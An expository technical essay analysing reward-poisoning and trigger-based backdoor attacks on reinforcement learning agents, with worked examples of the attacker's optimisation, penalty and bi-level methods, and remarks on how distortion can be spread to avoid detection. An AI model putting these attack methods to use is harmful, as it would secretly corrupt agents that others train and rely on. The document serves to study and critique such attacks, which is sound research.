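The NeurIPS meta-review relayed another criticism, that fixed data sets and such simple learners are far from real applications. It also noted that the formulation matches earlier work on bandits, a one-step form of reinforcement learning in which actions don't affect later states. The objectives do match, but a bandit attack needs no Bellman equation, because changing one reward doesn't affect the value of other choices.

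### What the attacker must know

The attacker in this model has the complete original data set and knows the agent's learning algorithm. If several estimates of the transition probabilities fit the data equally well, the attacker also knows which one the agent will pick.

*Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* (Li, Zhang and Wu, 2024) bases its optimisation problem on the framework of Ma and colleagues, but classes the original as white-box, meaning that the attacker knows how the environment works. Strictly, the attacker needs only the agent's estimate of the environment, which it can get from the data set. Even if that estimate is wrong, the attacker should plan with it, because the agent will too. But when an agent collects its own data during training, the attacker has no finished data set to read in advance.

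In *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) instead assume an attacker who knows the true rewards and transition probabilities but not the agent's algorithm. The agent maximises its average reward per step in a task that never ends, and the attacker wants the target policy's average to exceed that of every other policy by $\epsilon$. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are more than a million other policies, but Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the attacker need only compare the target with the 30 that differ from it in a single state. Finding the smallest reward change is again a convex problem with a solution for every target policy, and their lower bound on the size of that change extends the proof of Ma and colleagues.

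They also consider agents that learn while the attack is under way. An attacker can leave the rewards for the target actions unchanged and alter only the rewards for other actions. As the attack succeeds, the agent takes those other actions less often, so the attacker alters rewards less often too.

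## The backdoor as a constrained problem with a penalty

Ma and colleagues' minimisation works for any target policy. Zhang and colleagues turn it into a backdoor attack by choosing a target policy that behaves badly only in triggered states. Their attack changes only rewards, whereas an earlier version without a trigger, by Li and colleagues, also lets the attacker falsify the next state in each record.

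Work on defence starts from nearly the same minimisation problem. In *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the attacker solves it with full knowledge of the environment and does not use a trigger.

### The target backdoor policy

The attacker first trains an agent in the ordinary way and keeps its policy, $\pi_n$. The target backdoor policy $\pi^\dagger$ copies this policy in normal states and takes one bad action in triggered states:

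$$\pi^\dagger(a \mid s) = \pi_n(a \mid s) \;\text{ in every normal state } s, \qquad \pi^\dagger(a \mid \tilde s) = \mathbb{1}[a = a_{\text{bad}}] \;\text{ in every triggered state } \tilde s$$

The attacker chooses $a_{\text{bad}}$ separately for each task. Zhang and colleagues suggest the opposite of the normal policy's action for Hopper. For more complicated tasks, they point to the reward-minimising policy of Gong and colleagues, which can pick a different action in each triggered state.

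The attacker's choice of policy determines how much harm the backdoor does. The optimisation that follows only finds the way to teach that policy with the least effort, and does not measure damage.

A backdoored policy that copies $\pi_n$ also copies its mistakes. Bharti and colleagues required the backdoored policy to be optimal in normal play, but $\pi_n$ is only as good as the attacker's training. If $\pi_n$ makes a mistake in some normal state, the attacker has to alter rewards until the mistake becomes the best action there. If $\pi_n$ chooses at random between two actions, each would have to beat the other by the margin, which is impossible. Li and colleagues avoid this by allowing only target policies that pick a single action in each state. Zhang and colleagues write $\pi_n$ as a set of action probabilities, but their constraints also treat it as picking a single action in each state.

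### The constraints and the objective

Write $\Delta(s,a)$ for the reward distortion, $r(s,a)$ for the true reward and $\pi^\dagger_s$ for the action that the target policy takes in state $s$. The attacker solves

$$\min_{\Delta,\,Q}\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{s,a} \Delta(s,a)^2$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Delta(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, Q(s', \pi^\dagger_{s'}) \quad \text{for all } s, a$$

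$$Q(s,\pi^\dagger_s) \ge Q(s,a) + \epsilon \quad \text{for all } s \text{ and all } a \ne \pi^\dagger_s$$

The equality is the Bellman equation with the altered rewards. The inequality is the margin condition of Ma and colleagues, with a margin $\epsilon$ that Zhang and colleagues call the poison intensity. Together they make $\pi^\dagger$ the only optimal policy under the altered rewards. The agent need not compute Q-values, because $Q$ is part of the attacker's calculation and the optimal policy does not depend on the agent's learning algorithm.

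The objective is half the sum of the squared distortions, so it again favours many small changes over a few large ones. The factor of one half only simplifies the derivatives. Ma and colleagues measured the change over the records in a data set, so a common state counted more than a rare one. Here each state-action pair counts once, however often the agent encounters it.

### A normal state and a triggered state

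A small example, which is not from the paper, shows the calculation. It has two states, a normal state N and a triggered state T. In both states, the action "good" gives a reward of 1, the action "bad" gives a reward of 0, and both actions lead to N. The discount factor is 0.9 and the margin is 0.5. The target policy takes "good" in N and "bad" in T.

An agent that keeps taking "good" in N collects 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 10. So in both states, "good" is worth $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$ and "bad" is worth $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$. N already satisfies its constraint, because "good" leads by 1 and the constraint requires a lead of only 0.5. In T, "bad" is behind by 1 and must end up ahead by 0.5, so its value relative to "good" must rise by 1.5.

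Changing the rewards in N doesn't help, because both actions in T lead there and their values would rise or fall together. The attacker has to produce the whole swing in T, and squaring makes an even split cheapest. Adding 0.75 to the reward for "bad" and subtracting 0.75 from the reward for "good" costs

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.75^2 + 0.75^2) = 0.5625$$

Teaching a more harmful action has a higher cost. If "good" gave a reward of 2 in T instead of 1, the agent would lose twice as much by taking "bad", and the swing would be 2.5. Each change would be 1.25 and the cost would be 1.5625, nearly three times as high.

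The margin applies to normal states too, even where the agent already behaves as the attacker wants. In N the natural lead is 1, so the attacker must change rewards there if the margin is above 1. With a margin of 2, the attacker must add 0.5 to the reward for "good" in N and subtract 0.5 from the reward for "bad". A larger environment will usually contain some normal states in which the two best actions are nearly equal, and even a small margin requires changes in those states. Zhang and colleagues tried margins from 0.01 to 4.

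### Moving the margin into the objective

With many states and actions, there are too many inequalities to handle one by one. Zhang and colleagues drop them as constraints and instead charge for breaking them:

$$\min_{\Delta,\,Q}\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{s,a} \Delta(s,a)^2 \;+\; \frac{\rho}{2} \sum_{s,\,a \ne \pi^\dagger_s} \Phi\big(Q(s,a) + \epsilon - Q(s,\pi^\dagger_s)\big)^2$$

The expression inside $\Phi$ is the shortfall, the amount by which the target action misses its required lead over action $a$. The function $\Phi$, called a hinge, keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so a lead larger than necessary adds no penalty. Squaring the hinge makes the penalty rise smoothly from zero. The coefficient $\rho$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the distortion. The Bellman equation stays as a constraint, because penalising violations of it would bias the estimates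 of an attacker who does not know the transition probabilities.

Before the attack, the shortfall in N is $9 + 0.5 - 10 = -0.5$, which $\Phi$ turns into zero. In T it is $10 + 0.5 - 9 = 1.5$. If the attacker changes both rewards in T by $x$, the shortfall drops to $1.5 - 2x$ and the total to minimise is

$$x^2 + \frac{\rho}{2}(1.5 - 2x)^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$x = \frac{1.5\,\rho}{1 + 2\rho}$$

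| Penalty coefficient | Change to each reward in T | Lead of "bad" over "good" in T | Distortion cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.375 | −0.250 | 0.141 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.682 | 0.364 | 0.465 |
| 20 | 0.732 | 0.463 | 0.535 |
| 100 | 0.746 | 0.493 | 0.557 |
| Exact constraint | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.5625 |

With a penalty coefficient of 0.5, the agent still prefers "good" in T, so there is no backdoor. At 1, the two actions tie. Above 1, the agent learns the backdoor, but the other action's lead over "good" never quite reaches the margin of 0.5.

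At a coefficient of 20, the penalised solution gives "bad" a lead of 0.463 with the least possible distortion of the rewards. In general, if another set of rewards had less distortion and no larger shortfalls, its total would be lower, so the penalised solution would not be the minimum. A finite coefficient therefore gives a solution to the constrained problem with a smaller margin than the attacker specified.

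Whether that smaller margin is still positive depends on the original one. For a general $\epsilon$ the swing is $1 + \epsilon$, and "bad" ends up ahead only if

$$\rho > \frac{1}{2\epsilon}$$

A coefficient above 1 is enough when the margin is 0.5, but it must exceed 50 when the margin is 0.01. With the smaller margin and a coefficient of 20, the two changes add up to 0.985, just short of the 1 needed for a tie. The attacker has then distorted the rewards almost as much as necessary, but the agent still takes "good".

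The threshold of 50 is specific to this example. Suppose that, alongside "bad", T offered nine actions that each give a reward of 1 and lead to N. Each would add a term to the penalty that pushes up the reward for "bad", so the threshold at a margin of 0.01 would fall to 10. It would rise again if "bad" started further behind. Zhang and colleagues kept the coefficient at 20 in their tests, including those with a margin of 0.01. At that margin, the backdoor had the least effect in CartPole, a task with only two actions. A low coefficient cannot be the whole explanation, because CartPole also showed the smallest effect at every larger margin.

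### Why the coefficient has to grow

The shortfall persists because a squared penalty is almost flat near zero. If the attacker in the example has met the margin exactly and then slightly reduces both changes, the distortion falls immediately, while the penalty grows only with the square of the tiny shortfall. At a coefficient of 20, accepting a lead of 0.463 lowers the distortion by 0.027 and adds only 0.013 in penalty. Raising the coefficient makes the best shortfall smaller but never zero.

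*Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods*, a textbook chapter on constrained optimisation, treats the squared penalty as a series of problems. The first uses a moderate penalty coefficient, and each later problem uses a larger one and starts from the previous solution. If each problem is solved exactly and the coefficient grows without limit, any point the solutions converge to solves the original constrained problem. The chapter proves this for equality constraints. Hauser (2005), in *The Penalty Function Method*, gives a proof that covers inequalities like the margin, but it guarantees only a point that satisfies the standard first-order conditions for an optimum.

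Li et al. and Zhang et al. both say that the coefficient should increase during the attack. In the maze where Li et al. tested their version, the agent receives a reward of −1 for each move, −5 for grey cells and 10 for the goal. The target policy leads through the grey cells. They set the margin at 1.0, and the agent's Q-values at the cell where the two routes split differed by 1.0, averaged over five runs. This matches the theory's prediction for a coefficient that has grown large enough, at least in a maze small enough to store every Q-value in a table. Zhang et al. also write the coefficient as a sequence in their algorithm, but report a single value of 20.

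Hauser shows that the shortfall shrinks only in proportion to $1/\rho$, so halving it requires roughly doubling the penalty coefficient $\rho$. In the example, the shortfall is $1.5/(1+2\rho)$, so reducing it to 0.001 takes a coefficient of about 750.

Large coefficients also make the problem harder to solve. In the example, the curvature of the total is $1 + 2\rho$ when the attacker changes the size of the swing, but only 1 when the attacker changes how the two rewards share it. Gradient descent needs steps small enough for the direction with higher curvature. At a coefficient of 20, a step of $1/41$ suits that direction but corrects only about 2.4% of any error in the sharing. At a coefficient of 750, the step shrinks to $1/1501$ and corrects less than 0.1%. This is called ill-conditioning, and it is the usual reason for raising the coefficient gradually instead of starting with a very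 large one.

Without the square, the coefficient does not need to be infinite. The penalty grows in proportion to the shortfall, so violating the constraint never improves the objective once the coefficient exceeds a finite threshold. For T that threshold is 0.75, and any higher coefficient gives optimal changes of exactly 0.75 each and a lead of exactly 0.5. However, the penalty has a sharp corner where the shortfall reaches zero, which complicates methods that rely on smooth gradients.

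In *Convergence Rate of a Penalty Method for Strongly Convex Problems*, Nedić and Tatarenko (2020) replace the penalty's sharp corner with a smooth curve near the constraint boundary and keep the penalty linear for large violations. The penalty becomes positive slightly before the constraint is violated, so the minimum of the penalised problem can satisfy the constraint. They note that penalties on squared distances typically lead to solutions that violate it. They prove that if the penalty coefficient grows and the curved part narrows over time, their method converges to the exact solution, with an average error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$ after $k$ steps.

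Li and colleagues cite that paper for their growing coefficient, but its theorem covers a different penalty from their squared hinge. The theorem also assumes linear constraints and a strongly convex objective, meaning one that curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. The attack meets both conditions if the attacker knows the transition probabilities and stores one Q-value for each state and action. Each distortion is then a linear function of the Q-values, so its square is convex. Zhang and colleagues represent both the distortion and the Q-values with neural networks, so this linear relationship no longer holds. Training could then settle at a point that no small adjustment improves but that is not the optimal attack, no matter how the coefficient grows.

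### How distortion reaches untriggered states

In the two-state example the attacker changes only the triggered state, but Zhang and colleagues say that their method spreads subtle changes over many states without a trigger. Adding a state B, reached by taking "bad" in T, shows how. B has the same rewards as N, 1 for "good" and 0 for "bad", and always leads to N. B is a normal state, so the target policy takes "good" there.

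Without an attack, the values don't change. B and N are both worth 10, so in T "bad" is still worth 9 and "good" is still worth 10, and the swing is still 1.5. But the two actions in T now lead to different futures, and the attacker can make one better and the other worse.

Raising the reward for "good" in B by 1 adds 0.9 to the value of "bad" in T, one step earlier, and nothing to the value of "good" in T. Changing the reward for "good" in N affects both values, because "good" leads from T to N in one step and "bad" in two. The agent collects that reward at every step in N, so cutting it by 1 lowers the value of N by 10. This lowers the value of "good" in T by 9 and the value of "bad" by 8.1, so "bad" gains 0.9 relative to "good". Changing either reward in T by 1 changes the gap between the two values by 1.

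The cheapest attack uses all four rewards, each in proportion to its effect on the gap. Writing $k$ for the size of the changes in T,

$$k + k + 0.9 \times 0.9k + 0.9 \times 0.9k = 3.62\,k = 1.5$$

so $k$ is 0.414 and the other two changes are $0.9k = 0.373$.

| State and action | True reward | Distortion | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, bad | 0 | +0.414 | 0.414 |
| T, good | 1 | −0.414 | 0.586 |
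| B, good | 1 | +0.373 | 1.373 |
| N, good | 1 | −0.373 | 0.627 |

The cost drops from 0.5625 to 0.311, and 45% of it now lies in states without a trigger. "Bad" leads in T by exactly 0.5, and "good" is still the best action in N and B. Inserting a second state like B on the way back to N would reduce the cost further, to 0.176, with 69% of it outside T. The largest single change would then be a cut of 0.401 in N. A task such as CartPole leaves plenty of room for this kind of spreading, because pushing left and pushing right lead to quite different series of states.

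It also leaves less slack in normal behaviour, since the lead of "good" over "bad" in N falls from 1 to 0.627. In the two-state example, the attacker could demand a margin of up to 1 before the constraint in N began to matter, but here the limit is about 0.6.

The second attack may not be better hidden, even though it has a lower objective value. An agent that behaves normally spends nearly all its time in N. The first attack leaves the rewards there unchanged, so only the rare records from T look odd. The second lowers almost every reward the agent receives from 1 to 0.627, and anyone who compared the return recorded in training with a clean agent's would find it 37% lower. The objective doesn't reflect this because it counts each state once, however often the agent visits it.

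The best attack changes if distortion is measured by counting records, as Ma and colleagues did. If "good" in N appears 100 times as often as each of the other three pairs, changing its reward adds 100 times as much distortion. The attack with the least distortion then cuts that reward by only 0.005 and puts the rest of the change near the trigger, with 0.532 on each action in T and 0.479 on "good" in B. So the spreading that Zhang and colleagues describe comes partly from the environment and partly from how they chose to measure distortion.

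### Penalties and Lagrange multipliers

The standard alternative to a penalty is a Lagrange multiplier, a price for each unit of shortfall that the method adjusts until the constraint holds. For T with a price $\mu$, the attacker minimises

$$x^2 + \mu\,(1.5 - 2x)$$

and the best change is $x = \mu$. The right price is therefore 0.75. The method can find it by starting at zero and repeatedly raising the price by, say, a quarter of the remaining shortfall, which gives 0.375, 0.563, 0.656 and so on towards 0.75. Nothing has to grow without limit, and the lead ends up at exactly 0.5.

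A squared penalty also places an effective weight on the constraint, equal to the coefficient times the shortfall. At a coefficient of 20 this weight is $20 \times 0.0366 = 0.732$, and it approaches 0.75 as the coefficient grows. The weight is positive only while some shortfall remains, whereas a multiplier keeps its value after the shortfall is gone.

Li and colleagues chose penalties because multipliers add a variable for each inequality, and the problem has many inequalities. For the robot tasks, Zhang and colleagues divided each dimension of the action into eight values. Hopper's actions have three dimensions, which makes 512 possible actions and 511 inequalities in every state. Walker2D, a two-legged robot whose actions have six dimensions, has 262,143 inequalities in every state. Nedić and Tatarenko also favour penalties, because methods that use projections or multipliers may have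 to process every constraint at each step, while their method processes one at a time.

This argument is strongest for small problems whose values are stored in tables. When neural networks compute the distortion and the Q-values for every state and action, a third network could compute the multipliers. That would add one more network to train, instead of hundreds of thousands of separate multipliers per state.

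In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) make a broader case against penalties, objecting to the common practice of adding a constrained quantity to the objective with a fixed weight. In T, this would reward any increase in the lead of "bad", even beyond the margin. A weight of 0.5 would then produce a tie, a weight of 1 would produce a lead of 1, and only a weight of exactly 0.75 would produce a lead of 0.5. In one of their experiments, a classifier had to assign an average probability of at least 70% to one class. None of the 20 fixed weights they tried produced an average of 70%, but adjusting a multiplier did so with 15 of the 20 step sizes they tried.

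This objection mostly does not apply to the squared hinge, and Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exempt classical penalties that apply only when a constraint is violated. Too high a coefficient does not push the lead past the margin, so in the example any coefficient of 20 or more brings the lead within 0.04 of the target. Their complaint that a fixed weight turns a requirement into a trade-off still partly applies if the coefficient stays at 20, because the attacker gets a slightly smaller margin than the one specified.

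Ramirez and colleagues concede that multipliers can oscillate or diverge when the problem is not convex, that they fluctuate when the method estimates constraints from small samples, and that damping, the usual remedy, adds more settings to choose. If each state in a backdoor attack had its own multipliers, the attacker could update them only when that state appeared in the data. This would seldom happen for triggered states, which Zhang and colleagues choose because they are rare.

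The two methods can also work together. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides *Penalty Methods* describe two ways to make the solution converge, using either a very large coefficient or a good estimate of the multiplier. The method of multipliers takes the second approach. It keeps a squared penalty and, after each round, adds the coefficient times the shortfall to the multiplier. In T, with the coefficient fixed at 20, the shortfall is 0.037 after the first round and 0.0009 after the second. A penalty alone would need a coefficient of 840 to make the shortfall that small.

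## The two-level form for an attacker who does not know the dynamics

A black-box attacker still cannot compute the Bellman constraint in the penalised problem, because the constraint averages over all possible next states, weighted by their transition probabilities, and this attacker only sees which state followed each action. In 2024, Li and colleagues found a way to solve the problem from observed transitions, and Zhang and colleagues reused it for backdoors in 2025. Turning the Bellman equation into a second penalty would be simpler, but this runs into the double-sampling problem.

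### The double-sampling problem

Suppose an action leads to one of two states, High or Low, with equal probability. High has a value of 10, Low has a value of 0, and there is no discounting. The average value of the next state is 5, and the attacker's Q-value for the action is the immediate reward plus 5, so the Bellman equation holds and the penalty should be zero.

But the attacker sees one next state at a time. If it is High, the error appears to be $5 - 10 = -5$, and if it is Low, the error appears to be 5. The mean error is 0, but the square is 25 either way, so the average squared error is 25. In general,

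$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\text{one-sample error})^2\big] = (\text{mean error})^2 + \gamma^2\,\mathrm{Var}\big[V(s')\big]$$

where $V(s')$ is the value of the next state under the target policy. The variance comes from the environment's randomness and has nothing to do with whether the Bellman equation holds. An attacker who minimised the average squared error would reduce this variance too, by pulling the values of High and Low together when neither needed to change.

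The gradient shows where the bias enters. Let $e(s,a)$ be the true Bellman error, with $\bar r$ as the altered reward. The derivative of the penalty with respect to the value of a possible next state $x$ is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial V(x)}\,\tfrac12 e(s,a)^2 = -\gamma\,P(x \mid s,a)\Big(Q(s,a) - \bar r(s,a) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big)$$

This multiplies one transition probability by a sum containing others. To estimate it without bias, the attacker needs two independently sampled next states, one for the error and one for the factor in front. The table shows the four equally likely pairs when $x$ is High.

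| Next state used for the error | Next state used for the factor | Error | Factor | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | −5 | −1 | 5 |
| High | Low | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | High | 5 | −1 | −5 |
| Low | Low | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The products average 0, which is the correct gradient. If the attacker uses the same sample twice, only the first and last rows can occur, and the average is 2.5. Gradient descent then lowers the value of High and, by the same reasoning, raises the value of Low until both equal 5.

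A second sample requires the agent to return to exactly the same state and repeat the action. Li and colleagues consider this unrealistic in most applications, because it takes a simulator that can replay a step on demand.

The problem disappears if each action has only one possible outcome, because the variance is then zero. Zhang and colleagues tested their attack on CartPole, Hopper and Walker2D, which have deterministic physics in their standard versions. The simple penalty would have been unbiased there, so those tests cannot show that the reformulation is necessary.

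### Fitting the reward change first

Li and colleagues split the problem into two levels. The upper level chooses the Q-values, and the lower level finds the reward changes that make the Bellman equation hold for them. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, where $\Delta$ is the reward distortion, the problem is

$$\min_{Q}\; \frac12\sum_{s,a}\Delta^*(s,a)^2 + \frac{\rho}{2}\sum_{s,\,a\ne\pi^\dagger_s}\Phi\big(Q(s,a)+\epsilon-Q(s,\pi^\dagger_s)\big)^2$$

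$$\text{where}\quad \Delta^* = \arg\min_{\Delta}\;\sum_{s,a}\frac12\Big(r(s,a)+\Delta(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,Q(s',\pi^\dagger_{s'})-Q(s,a)\Big)^2$$

This problem is bi-level in a different sense from Ma and colleagues' problem. Its lower level is a least-squares fit that the attacker carries out, whereas theirs was the agent's own learning problem. The agent's learning does not need a separate level here because the margin already makes the target policy optimal.

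The lower level has a closed-form solution. Each $\Delta(s,a)$ appears in only one squared term, so the attacker can make every term zero by setting

$$\Delta^*(s,a) = Q(s,a) - r(s,a) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,Q(s',\pi^\dagger_{s'})$$

This is the Bellman equation rearranged. A distortion therefore solves the lower level if and only if it satisfies the original constraint. The upper objective is also unchanged, so the two forms have the same solutions.

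The attacker cannot simply substitute this formula into the upper objective and drop the lower level, because $\Delta^*$ contains the unknown average over next states and the objective squares it. In the example with High and Low, no reward change is necessary, so the distortion cost is zero. An attacker who used a single next state in place of the average would get a distortion of 5 or $-5$, and a cost of 12.5 in either case.

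Keeping a separate estimate of $\Delta$ avoids this because the attacker averages first and squares afterwards. The least-squares fit to the samples 5 and $-5$ is their mean, 0. The leftover squared error of 25 is the same for every choice of $\Delta$, so it does not affect the fit. It would affect the fit if the lower level could also adjust the Q-values, which is why Li and colleagues leave them in the upper level.

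They also considered a method by Dai and colleagues from 2018, which rewrites a squared error as a maximum:

$$\tfrac12 e^2 = \max_{\nu}\;\big(\nu e - \tfrac12\nu^2\big)$$

The error is no longer squared, so one sample is enough, and the auxiliary variable $\nu$ estimates the mean error. Li and colleagues rejected this approach, as they did Lagrange multipliers, because it adds variables. Their own method also stores an estimate for each state and action, but that estimate is the reward change, which the attacker needs anyway.

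### From the upper gradient to a single loop

Changing the Q-value of action $b$ in state $x$ affects the distortion in two ways. Raising $Q(x,b)$ by 1 raises the required reward change for that pair by 1. If $b$ is the target action in $x$, it also makes $x$ more valuable, so every action that can lead to $x$ needs less extra reward. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial Q(x,b)} = \Delta^*(x,b) \;-\; \mathbb{1}[b=\pi^\dagger_x]\,\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(x \mid s,a)\,\Delta^*(s,a) \;+\; g(x,b)$$

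where $F$ is the upper objective and $g$ comes from the margin penalty:

$$g(x,b) = \begin{cases} \rho\,\Phi\big(Q(x,b)+\epsilon-Q(x,\pi^\dagger_x)\big) & \text{if } b\ne\pi^\dagger_x \\[1ex] -\rho\displaystyle\sum_{a\ne b}\Phi\big(Q(x,a)+\epsilon-Q(x,b)\big) & \text{if } b=\pi^\dagger_x \end{cases}$$

The penalty pushes the target action's Q-value up and the other Q-values down until the target has its margin.

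Solving the lower level completely before each upper step would take many samples. Li and colleagues instead use a single loop, which takes one small step on each level per record. For a record of state $s$, action $a$, reward $r$ and next state $s'$, the attacker first moves its estimate of the reward change part of the way towards the value this sample suggests:

$$\Delta(s,a) \leftarrow \Delta(s,a) + \alpha\big[Q(s,a)-r-\gamma Q(s',\pi^\dagger_{s'})-\Delta(s,a)\big]$$

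It then adjusts two Q-values, one for the recorded action and one for the target action in the next state:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) - \beta\big[\Delta(s,a)+g(s,a)\big]$$

$$Q(s',\pi^\dagger_{s'}) \leftarrow Q(s',\pi^\dagger_{s'}) + \beta\gamma\,\Delta(s,a)$$

The last step accounts for the sum in the gradient. The attacker does not know which actions lead to $x$ or how often, but can see in the record each time one does. The frequency of the updates therefore accounts for the transition probabilities. The agent trains on the altered rewards $r + \Delta$.

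In the two-state example from the penalty method, the Q-values in the triggered state T start at 10 for "good" and 9 for "bad", the margin is 0.5 and the penalty coefficient is 20. Suppose each round of the loop contains one record of each action in T, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.01$. In the first round, the reward changes stay at zero because the Q-values match the true rewards. The shortfall of 1.5 produces a push of $20 \times 1.5 = 30$, which, multiplied by $\beta$, raises "bad" to 9.3 and lowers "good" to 9.7. In the second round, matching these new values would require reward changes of $+0.3$ and $-0.3$. The estimates move halfway, to $+0.15$ and $-0.15$, and the Q-values move to about 9.48 and 9.52. The loop converges to reward changes of 0.732 in each direction, with "bad" ahead by 0.463, the same as the direct solution of the penalised problem.

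With random transitions and a fixed step size, the estimates keep fluctuating. In the example with High and Low, a step size of $\alpha = 0.1$ leaves the reward change varying around zero with a standard deviation of about 1.15. The agent trains on these fluctuating rewards, so the distortion is larger than the optimal solution requires.

The algorithm of Li and colleagues, as written, also reintroduces a little of the double-sampling bias, because it updates $\Delta$ with one sampled next state and then uses the new $\Delta$ and the same next state to update the Q-values. If $\Delta$ starts at zero and $\alpha = 0.1$, seeing High changes $\Delta$ to $-0.5$, which immediately lowers the value of High. The bias is a tenth of what the simple penalty would produce, and it shrinks to zero as $\alpha$ does. The formulas of Zhang and colleagues use the estimate from before the update, which avoids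 the problem if the records are new.

### The maze test

Li and colleagues tested the method in the maze with grey cells, on an agent that used Q-learning, which updates a table of Q-values from experience. On each move the agent stays where it is with probability 0.7, so next states are random and the double-sampling problem arises. If two neighbouring cells differ in value by 2, the simple penalty for an action that leads from one to the other would be too high by $0.9^2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 \times 2^2 = 0.68$, before any weighting.

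Without the attack, the agent moves right from the starting cell, whereas the target policy is to move down. The attacker raised the reward for going down and lowered the reward for going right. This produced the margin of 1.0 and made the agent's Q-values converge to the ones the attacker had computed.

In this version the attacker can also falsify the next state in a record. With probability $\delta(s,a)$, it replaces the true next state with one drawn at random from all the states that could have followed. The agent then learns from the altered transition probabilities

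$$\bar P_\delta(s' \mid s,a) = (1-\delta)\,P(s' \mid s,a) + \frac{\delta}{|S'_{s,a}|}$$

for each $s'$ in $S'_{s,a}$, the set of states reachable from $s$ by action $a$. The attacker therefore has to know this set, a small exception to the black-box assumption, although Li and colleagues argue that it could learn the set by watching the agent. If a move in the maze either succeeds or leaves the agent in place, its recorded chance of success is $0.3 + 0.2\delta$. The attacker can raise it to 0.5 but cannot lower it below 0.3.

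Changing transitions reduces the need to change rewards. Suppose the current cell is worth 0 and the next is worth 5, and the attacker would otherwise have to add 1.5 to the reward for moving. The average next-state value is naturally 1.5, and random replacement raises it to as much as 2.5. After discounting, this saves up to 0.9 of the extra reward. If $\rho_\delta$ is the weight on transition changes and these state values stay fixed, the attacker minimises

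$$\tfrac12(1.5-0.9\,\delta)^2 + \tfrac{\rho_\delta}{2}\,\delta^2$$

With a weight of 2, the best choice is to replace 48% of next states and add 1.07 to the reward. With a weight of 8, it is to replace 15% and add 1.36. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in the maze, where a higher weight led to fewer altered transitions and larger reward changes. Their default weight was 2. (One intermediate formula in their derivation has the wrong sign, but the gradient that the algorithm uses is correct.)

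Falsified transitions could reveal the attack, because each record in an ordinary run should begin where the previous one ended, and the record after a falsified one may not. The maze test avoids this problem because every round produces a separate record for each state and action instead of a continuous run. Zhang and colleagues changed only rewards, partly because altering states makes the environment's behaviour inconsistent, which makes the attack easier to detect.

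The method worked in the maze, a small random environment with evenly sampled data. Li and colleagues did not run the simple penalty for comparison, so the result does not show how much the two-level form contributed.

### Rarely visited states

The upper objective gives equal weight to every state and action, but the single loop updates only those that appear in the data. In the maze, all states and actions appear equally often. Zhang and colleagues take their data from the agent's own training, where triggered states are rare by design.

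This slows the attack down. With a table of values and a step size of 0.1, each visit closes a tenth of the gap between the current reward change and the correct one, so closing 99% of the gap takes 44 visits. That takes about 88 records for a state that appears in half of them, but about 44,000 for a triggered state that appears once in a thousand, even if the correct reward change stays fixed. In practice, it shifts as the Q-values change.

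Uneven visits also change the solution the loop settles on, much as counting distortion by records did in the three-state example, so the loop does not solve the stated problem. Suppose T makes up 1% of the records in that example, with both its actions equally common, and the agent takes "good" everywhere else. On average, the sampled updates then settle on cutting the reward for "good" in N by about 0.002, whereas the exact solution cuts it by 0.373.

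Sampling also makes the margin penalty uneven. When there are two actions, the objective pushes the target action up and the other down equally hard. The sampled version pushes an action only when the agent takes it. If the agent takes the target action nine times as often as the other, the target action gets nine times the push, and the updates no longer follow the gradient of the stated objective.

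### When neural networks replace the tables

Li and colleagues stored a separate reward change for each state and action, while Zhang and colleagues use neural networks. Zhang and colleagues say the equivalence of the two forms is "clear" from the closed-form solution, but this assumes the lower level can set every reward change independently, which a network may not be able to do.

Suppose the network is too coarse to distinguish a triggered state from a neighbouring normal one. The triggered state needs a reward change of 0.75 and the normal state needs none. If the normal state appears 99 times as often, the least-squares fit gives both a change of 0.0075. The Bellman equation then does not hold in the triggered state, and the agent does not learn the backdoor. This failure would not show up in the upper-level problem, because the attacker's own Q-values can still meet the margin while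 the estimated distortion is close to zero.

Sharing can also help the attacker, because a network can apply what it learns about one Hopper head angle to nearby angles. Its learning about a rare triggered state therefore does not depend only on visits to that state. However, the trigger range is only one degree wide and the target action changes abruptly at its edges, so what the network learns from normal states on either side will often be wrong inside that range.

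### What convergence theory covers

Li and colleagues leave the convergence analysis of their algorithm to future work. Both attack papers cite general theory on bi-level problems, but neither checks whether the theory's conditions hold.

Ghadimi and Wang (2018), in *Approximation Methods for Bilevel Programming*, studied problems in which the lower-level objective $g(x,y)$ is strongly convex in the lower variable $y$. The lower level then has a single solution $y^*(x)$ that changes smoothly with the upper variable $x$. The gradient of the upper objective $f$ is

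$$\nabla_x f - \nabla^2_{xy}g\,\big[\nabla^2_{yy}g\big]^{-1}\nabla_y f$$

evaluated at $y^*(x)$. In the tabular attack, $x$ is the list of Q-values and $y$ the list of reward changes. The curvature of the lower-level objective is 1 in every direction, so the matrix inverse, usually the expensive part, is just the identity. The formula then reduces to the upper gradient derived above.

The method uses two loops and solves the lower-level problem more accurately before each successive upper-level step. If the upper-level objective is also strongly convex, reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ lower-level samples, so halving the error takes about four times as many. If the upper-level objective is not convex, the method takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^3$ samples and is guaranteed only to approach a stationary point, where the gradient is zero.

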